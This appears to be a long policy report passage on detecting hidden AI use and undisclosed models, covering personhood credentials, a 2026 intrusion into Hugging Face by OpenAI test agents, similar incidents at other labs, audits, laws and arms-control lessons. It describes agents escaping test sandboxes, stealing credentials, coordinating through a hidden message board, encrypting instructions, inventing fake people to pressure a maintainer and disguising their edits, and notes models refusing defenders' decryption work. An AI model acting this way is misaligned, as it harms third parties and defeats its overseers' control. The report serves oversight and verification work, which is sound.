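Biometric schemes strengthen the first step. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, photographs an applicant's irises with a special camera, converts the image into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. This shows a living person was present and had not enrolled before. A face scan at each login could show the same person is there now. Remote checks are easier to fool. Most of the 34 scam insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* described using face-swapping software in brief "verification" video calls.

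Identifiers for AI agents label the AI systems instead of the people. An operator registers an agent, the agent signs its messages with a registered key, and a website can look up which system it is and who is responsible for it. A valid signature proves that a message came from whoever holds that agent's key. Identifiers help when operators are honest, but an unregistered agent can still pose as a person. To prevent that, a society would have to require every account to carry either a personhood credential or an agent identifier.

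Even then, a real person could hold the credential and pass every face scan while an AI decided what to say and do. The scam industry already works partly this way. All 34 insiders said their operations used ChatGPT daily, and workers routinely pasted a victim's messages into it and copied out the reply. Those workers would pass a credential check because they are real people, and so would company directors who approve whatever an AI recommends.

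Credentials are better at limiting how many AI accounts someone can run than at preventing a single one, which a person can run with their own credential. With one account per person, the Zurich team would have needed 34 people to run its 34 accounts. Someone who wanted a thousand AI accounts would have to borrow credentials from a thousand people, any of whom might report the scheme.

### What proof of personhood costs in privacy

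Critics fear that a credential needed everywhere would become a tool for tracking people. Zero-knowledge proofs and separate pseudonyms partly address this, because they prevent the issuer and the websites from following a person from site to site by the credential alone. Websites can still recognise people in other ways, such as by their internet address. Critics also worry about biometrics, because people can't replace their irises if the data is stolen. Supporters reply that a scheme can delete the iris images and divide the codes made from them among several organisations, but it has to keep some form of the codes to recognise a second enrolment. Authorities in Kenya in 2023 and Spain in 2024 ordered World to suspend its data collection.

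A single issuer could also exclude people who lack documents, or cut off a dissident from every website at once. Allowing several issuers reduces that power but lets one person collect several credentials, which loosens the limit on accounts. People could also sell or lend their credentials. Frequent face scans would make this harder, but they would also record when and where each person was online, which could deter an employee who wants to report a hidden AI project anonymously.

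## Incidents in which AI agents acted outside their tests

In July 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) used real users' login credentials to help break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face had to work out whether the intruder was a person or an AI, and then whose AI it was. A society looking for AIs behind human identities would face the same two questions, so the case gives some idea of how hard they are to answer.

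The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They got onto the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test, and set out to steal them.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the first signs appeared on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. That day, agents used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online to create files on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was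 connected with the July intrusion. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet use.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A second alarm followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity overloaded the server. Responders discovered that the agents had administrator rights over the server and took it offline. The incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

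OpenAI therefore had evidence of agents getting out more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's internal systems. The company accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response. It also says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe, but the tests ran without them.

### Two investigations of one intruder

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were taking over an outside machine to use as a base. By OpenAI's account, they first extracted information from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, so the agents were inside for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings during that time, but nobody gave them high enough priority or connected them,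 according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack on the company. Hugging Face cited many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, and software that looked like a framework for AI security research. Its later timeline, summarized in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds.

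Most of the intruder's actions failed, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but it kept finding new approaches. This is better evidence that an AI was involved than the attack's speed, because ordinary attack programs are fast too but can only try what their authors planned for. A human team would struggle to improvise at that pace for four days.

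Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's systems. While stopping the intrusion, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the machine the agents had used as their base. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions. Hugging Face first tried to decipher them with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

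Hugging Face could not identify the model from any of this. It wrote on 16 July that the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model that never had any. Many different models could have produced the same log of commands.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave before publishing its report.) On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about unusual activity in its own network. Its staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began to stop the test about five and a half hours after the alarm. They still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

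On 20 July, the two companies linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same outside account. OpenAI announced the next day that the models behind the attack were its own.

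| Finding | Established | Main evidence | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody had broken in | By 13 July | Security alerts | Hugging Face |
| The intruder was an AI | By 16 July | Log of more than 17,000 actions | Hugging Face, which recovered part of it from an outside machine |
| The AI was OpenAI's | 20 July | Matching credentials, server name and storage account | Each company held part |
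| About 700 agents took part | By 26 August | OpenAI's records of the agents' activity | OpenAI |

*Steps in attributing the Hugging Face intrusion.*

Identifying the agents' owner took nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face's production systems. It might have taken much longer if the agents had stopped on 13 July, because the alarm on 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Somebody might eventually have followed up the server name in Hugging Face's evidence, but it had not led to OpenAI by the announcement on 16 July. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity in its own network, but the later report shows that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

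Hugging Face's records were also a poor guide to the size of the operation. The company's summary refers to "the agent", but the evaluation group METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR carried out the review with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the review left out the warnings of May and June and the events of 19 July.

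### If the developer had stayed silent

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both Western companies, and OpenAI came forward within a day of making the connection. Schneier thinks the incident would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The two sides might then never have compared their evidence. Hugging Face could have pointed to a server name in its logs, and the developer could have replied that somebody had planted it.

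A developer can sometimes recognise an attack before any victim does, if the attacker uses a model that runs on the developer's own computers. In an earlier case, Anthropic said it had uncovered a large cyberattack carried out mainly by its own coding tool, and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). People had started that attack, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the Hugging Face intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack because no human directed it.

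With an open-weight or stolen model, the developer has no such records. An investigator could still establish that an AI was responsible, as Hugging Face did, but would have to find its owner the way police find any other hacker, through payments, rented servers and mistakes.

Counting and metering chips would not have helped much with the Hugging Face case, because the models ran in OpenAI's known research environment as part of a test the company had approved. Only their actions on other people's computers were hidden.

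### Breaches that the victims missed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. The company began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a model had broken into a real organisation during a hacking exercise. The models had been told that everything was simulated, but the test environment, supplied by the security firm Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

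The attacked organisations did not raise the alarm. Anthropic notified all three on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. In one attack, the model extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and the model stole some of the company's credentials. The site that hosted the package recognised it as malware and removed it automatically, but nobody outside Anthropic and Irregular realised that an AI had written it.

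Anthropic therefore discovered the earliest incident about three months after it happened, though the discovery took only two days once its staff looked. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Inspectors reading runs at random would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. Software makes it practical to read all the runs, but only for whoever has the transcripts.

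Anthropic later extended the search to 481 million transcripts and reported four incidents in total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many records and added one case, which suggests that the first search had covered the right records. This result is weaker evidence about incidents that the search method could not recognise.

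In early August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, again because of a mistake in Irregular's setup, as The News reported in *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Irregular had noticed the problem and told Meta, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta did not name the hacked company or say whether the model had exposed any data, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

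Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The public found out in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it and Google confirmed the details (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Until then, Google had been one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed a lapse of this kind (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). During those four months, anyone who inferred from Google's silence that it had had no such lapse would have been wrong.

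Irregular also ran the environment in a separate OpenAI incident reported on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Because the incidents at four developers share a supplier, they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than independent incidents would be. The shared supplier also made them easier to find, since Irregular and its other customers knew where to look once one customer had discovered the problem. Developers that used a different testing firm did not have this reason to check.

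### A government tester's own incident

Britain's AISI noticed its own case much sooner. The behaviour began on 25 July, in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. On 28 July, AISI's general network monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

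AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 actions, in 10 runs, that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it invented several people and used them to pressure a real volunteer who maintained the project. The volunteer refused the code.

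No researcher wrote this agent's cover story or approved its messages, unlike in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. The agent created the false identities because they might help it finish its task. The attempt failed, but the volunteer only had to judge the code, which is easier than judging whether its author is human. AISI worked with GitHub, where this happened, to inform the users the model had contacted.

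When somebody publicly challenged its code, the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI could follow this because it had records of the run, including what the agent wrote as it worked. An investigator who could see only the public pages would have found it harder to follow.

### Blaming an AI for an accident

In these incidents, people were slow to realise that an AI had acted. They could also make the opposite mistake. If five large organisations, including a bank and a government agency, had serious computer outages in the same week, a few months after the Hugging Face intrusion, many people would probably suspect an AI, even if every outage had an ordinary cause.

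Five such failures in one week could be a coincidence. If outages this prominent occur at random about once a week on average, the chance of five or more in a particular week is about 0.4 per cent, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17 per cent. The true average may be lower, which would make the cluster more surprising. But even if the failures had a common cause, it might not be an attack.

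If the organisations denied that anybody had attacked them, their denial would be some evidence that no attack happened, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face leaves thousands of traces. But they could have missed an attack. Hugging Face took more than two days to connect its own warnings, and two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

The public could not inspect the logs either. In July, two companies found the same credentials in their separate records, which was strong evidence that they had the same intruder. The only evidence for blaming an AI for the imagined outages would be their timing.

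A state that wrongly blamed a rival's AI for an accidental outage might retaliate or withdraw from an international agreement. The rival would then have to prove that none of its systems had been involved, which is another claim that something is absent.

### Incidents missing from the record

The published cases are only those that someone recognised and disclosed, so they cannot show how often AI agents act outside their limits. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. AISI is reviewing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

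Victims seem to detect intrusions unreliably. Of the three whose response is clear from OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. One in three is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. The true rate is probably towards the lower end, because the sample excludes breaches that neither the victim nor the developer has noticed. Hugging Face was also unusually capable, with its own AI system sorting its security alerts, and the attack was unusually conspicuous, with 17,600 actions to find.

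The agents in these cases may also have left more traces than a verifier should expect to find elsewhere. They were trying to solve a test, and concealment was at most a means to that end. An AI or an operator whose main aim was to stay hidden could do far less and do it more slowly. At one action an hour instead of one every 22 seconds, an agent would take about two years to do what OpenAI's agents did in four and a half days, but each day's log would contain only 24 actions.

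Nearly all the evidence about whose AI was responsible came from developers and testers who had recorded their models' work and were willing to search the records. OpenAI had such records and had received alarms, but it still needed an outside victim's help to fully understand what had happened. A member hiding a powerful AI would have the same kind of records and a strong reason to delete them. If the AI had taken control of the member, it might also be in charge of keeping the records.

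## Audits inside AI companies

An auditor tries to read a company's records before anything goes wrong. What an audit can establish depends on how much access the auditor has to the company and who decides what the auditor sees.

### How far inside

An auditor with the least access can only send a model questions and read its answers. METR worked mostly this way in June 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR (2026) concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set any upper bound by testing alone.

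Three months later, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from what Anthropic told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had more information than in June, but less of it was independent. Anthropic could also edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

An auditor who has the weights can train the model further, which was the best way to bring out hidden abilities in the sandbagging experiments. Reproducing someone else's test may also require the weights, says Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But she warns that a weaker model with a better harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent, can outperform a stronger one. The weights alone therefore don't show what a company's own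 agents can do.

Internal documents and interviews show what the company believes. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models, an internal team's draft review of that report, written answers to questions, and interviews with key staff.

Outsiders who read such material closely find mistakes. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to be strong evidence about the risk. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of later evidence, including its own tests.

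Auditing is harder when the company is dishonest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only this level. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and describes the top two as not yet feasible. A society would need the fourth level to show that nobody is hiding a powerful AI, because only at that level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

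### METR's verdict on Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

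An audit verdict that relies on a model's limited abilities goes out of date as models improve. It also depends on knowing what those limits are, which tests alone cannot establish.

METR's review of Anthropic's report was fairly light, since it used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. When a company could have suppressed a review, criticism in it is more credible than praise. But if a company used such a veto, the public might never learn that the review existed.

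METR had much better access for two reviews it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could describe the redacted evidence in general terms, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust that METR chose well among them.

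METR also found that OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents did not cover all of their activity, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### Assessors with a desk in the building

The deepest access outside evaluators have had so far is a continuing presence inside a company, which Amodei had called the key step for verifiability. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access much like an employee's. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy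 Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. That freedom is the protection against misuse of redactions, because, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides what falls into each category.

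A company can fail to give a complete account of its own models even when it wants to, and outside scrutiny had already helped Anthropic find a case it had missed. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the company's first search for break-ins had overlooked. These transcripts contained the fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found before it began the much wider search, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

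OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

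Critics soon said that the programme fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

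The rule about conversations matters a great deal for finding something hidden. Suppose that 50 of a company's 2,000 technical staff know about an undisclosed model, and assessors talk to 100 staff chosen at random. There is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one of them knows. If only one in ten of those who know would mention it, the assessors still have a 22 per cent chance of hearing about it. If the company picks the 100, the chance could be zero.

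Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted this scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restriction might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public. Without that right, outsiders might have taken an inconclusive result as mild reassurance.

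### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders usually learn that a model exists when its developer releases it. If the developer uses the model only internally, there may be no announcement, no public test, and no customers to notice what it can do. The Hugging Face intrusion became known because the agents attacked somebody else, but a model that writes code for its own developer has no victims to report it.

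Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased model, "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and was the company's strongest model in mid-July. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to write about it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most direct attempt to examine AI companies' most capable internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to these models, including their unedited reasoning, and none of the companies could veto the report. But METR relied on the companies' own confirmation that these were their best models, according to URIBurner's summary of the work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Any company could also have dropped out without the public knowing. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed against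 redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor important to its conclusions.

METR also judged that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make one hard to shut down, but expected that to change within months. Even an honest declaration by a company would omit such a deployment, because the company would not know about it.

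An auditor looking for an undisclosed model would do better to start with the company's chips than with its list of models. In the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 8 per cent of a year's capacity. An auditor with the full record of how the company allocated its computing could ask what that 8 per cent was for. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see these records, and the meters and re-running described earlier could help check them.

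Running a finished model is much easier to hide, because one server with eight chips is less than 0.01 per cent of the same data centre. In their pilots at OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce work with the models and tests that the company shows them, and do not search for hidden ones.

### What laws and agreements can compel

New York, California and Illinois now regulate the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois law, the first in any state to require independent audits every year. The European Commission's powers over AI providers took effect in August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,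 which sets out voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Main requirements | Could it reveal an undisclosed model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Only through an incident report or a whistleblower |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Only through an incident report |
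| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Possibly, if auditors look beyond the models the company lists |
| EU AI Act | Notification of models above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers | Possibly, but research and testing before release may be exempt |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Licensed verifiers with access to records, staff and systems | Yes, but only inside very large developers |
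| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Depends on standards not yet written |

*How far each measure reaches beyond the models that companies disclose.*

The state laws mostly check what a company says about itself. SB 53 covers internal models to some extent by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models, but a company that wanted to hide a model would leave it out.

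The fines are also small. New York's law, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. If a secret model were worth $100 million to its owner and the fine were the only penalty, the probability of detection would have to be about 99 per cent under the deterrence formula.

The EU can fine a provider 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission could learn of a model before its release. The Act's weak point is its exemption for research and development. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report, because their agents escaped from tests and hacked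 other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers those tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission has the least power to inspect the models that are hardest for outsiders to see. Both companies also disclosed the incidents themselves, so the investigations would not show whether the Commission could find a model on its own.

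The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would give auditors the strongest powers. It would create independent verification organisations, licensed by the government. The largest developers would have to hire one and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any material limits on its access. Its work would explicitly include models that the company uses only internally. Such a verifier could demand the company's computing records and might well find an undisclosed model.

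The bill has several gaps, however:

- Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. Large developers below that level would have annual audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.
- A developer that spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would escape both. The 7,900 H100s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year cost about $330 million at the prices Rahman uses.
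- Developers would have to register themselves and their owners, but not their models.
- Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.
- The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so it would do little to check a state project.

Under the Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already says that its embedded assessors fulfil its commitments under the Accord. If such a narrow programme is enough to satisfy the Accord, auditors will see only what each company chooses to show them. The Accord also doesn't bind any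 company other than these six.

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Such support could help with the problem METR described, that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has reasons to soften criticism of it.

### Employees who talk

An employee may know about a hidden model without needing permission to look for it. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections apply only to staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who trained a secret model might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal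 conduct, but keeping a model secret may not be illegal. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Insiders at AI companies spoke out before they had such protection. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks were not yet regulated. The next month, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about agreements that they said illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

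Those complaints concerned a company's conduct, but insiders have also exposed unreleased work. In November 2023, people familiar with the matter told Reuters about an OpenAI project called Q*, which some staff considered a breakthrough. Later reports connected it with the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI released ten months after the leak. Reuters had not seen the letter in which staff reportedly warned the board, and the early accounts gave little detail about what the system could do. Still, outsiders learned from the leak that the project existed, which is the hardest part of finding an internal model. SB 53 would not protect someone who leaked to a newspaper.

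There are better statistics on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these detected frauds, more than auditors did. If only about a third of frauds are ever detected, the figure that Epoch AI borrowed for its smuggling estimate, employees exposed roughly 6 per cent of all frauds. A large training run probably involves more people than a typical fraud, which would raise the chance that an employee exposes it, although most of them might see nothing wrong with the run.

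Dyck and colleagues also found that most of the employees whose names became known said they had lost their jobs or suffered in other ways at work. Financial rewards, which SB 53 does not offer, made a clear difference. In health care, where American law lets whistleblowers keep a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the detected frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

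## The record of arms-control verification

No law lets auditors from one country into the laboratories of another, so governments that want to check each other have to negotiate access by treaty. They have been doing this for more than fifty years, mostly to control nuclear weapons. In that time, inspectors missed a large weapons programme in Iraq and, twelve years later, failed to convince the United States that Iraq no longer had one.

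### Good at declared sites, poor at finding others

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares three kinds of agreement: treaties that forbid countries to acquire nuclear weapons, treaties that limit American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of checks in each group has had no known major failure. However, Baker found only a few known attempts at serious cheating, so this record is limited evidence that the checks work.

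Some of these systems also had targets that were easy to detect. A network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but a training run doesn't shake the ground as a nuclear explosion does. Under two of the missile treaties, monitors lived beside missile factories in the other country and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The traffic recorder described earlier would similarly check what leaves a data centre, but it would have to stop a file that fits on a pocket-sized drive.

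The early checks under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a harder task and did worse. Each country declared its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors checked that none had gone missing. This worked at the declared sites, where Baker found no country that had tried to divert enough material for a bomb, but countries that wanted a bomb built secret sites instead.

Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Under the early agreements, inspectors themselves exposed only one of the seven programmes, North Korea's, when they found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. That rate of one in seven is among the few real figures for how often inspectors find a hidden weapons programme, but it is statistically compatible with a true detection probability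 anywhere from less than 1 to 58 per cent. The figure may also be too high, because the seven include only programmes that eventually came to light.

None of the seven acquired a nuclear weapon while still in the treaty. Baker doubts that many other programmes remain secret, partly because countries usually want rivals to know about a weapon meant to deter them. This argument is weaker for AI, because a model can do research or break into computers for its owner without anyone else knowing it exists.

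### Iraq before 1991

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check the reactor fuel. Part of Iraq's secret weapons programme was in neighbouring buildings, which the inspectors did not routinely enter. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections.

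Baker lists four reasons experts give for this gap in the early agreements. The negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret sites and report them. They thought most countries could not produce bomb material without outside help. They considered wider access politically unacceptable, and they knew of no good method for finding undeclared sites.

Plans for verifying AI rely on similar assumptions. The traffic recorder is useful only if someone else finds the undeclared computers, and a compute threshold is useful only if small groups cannot build anything dangerous. The Iraqi case suggests that a scheme for known data centres should not take effect with the search for hidden ones left until later.

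### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after almost four years away. By the following March, a United Nations team under Hans Blix had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of many of them, but found no active programme to make chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Blix asked for several more months, but the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

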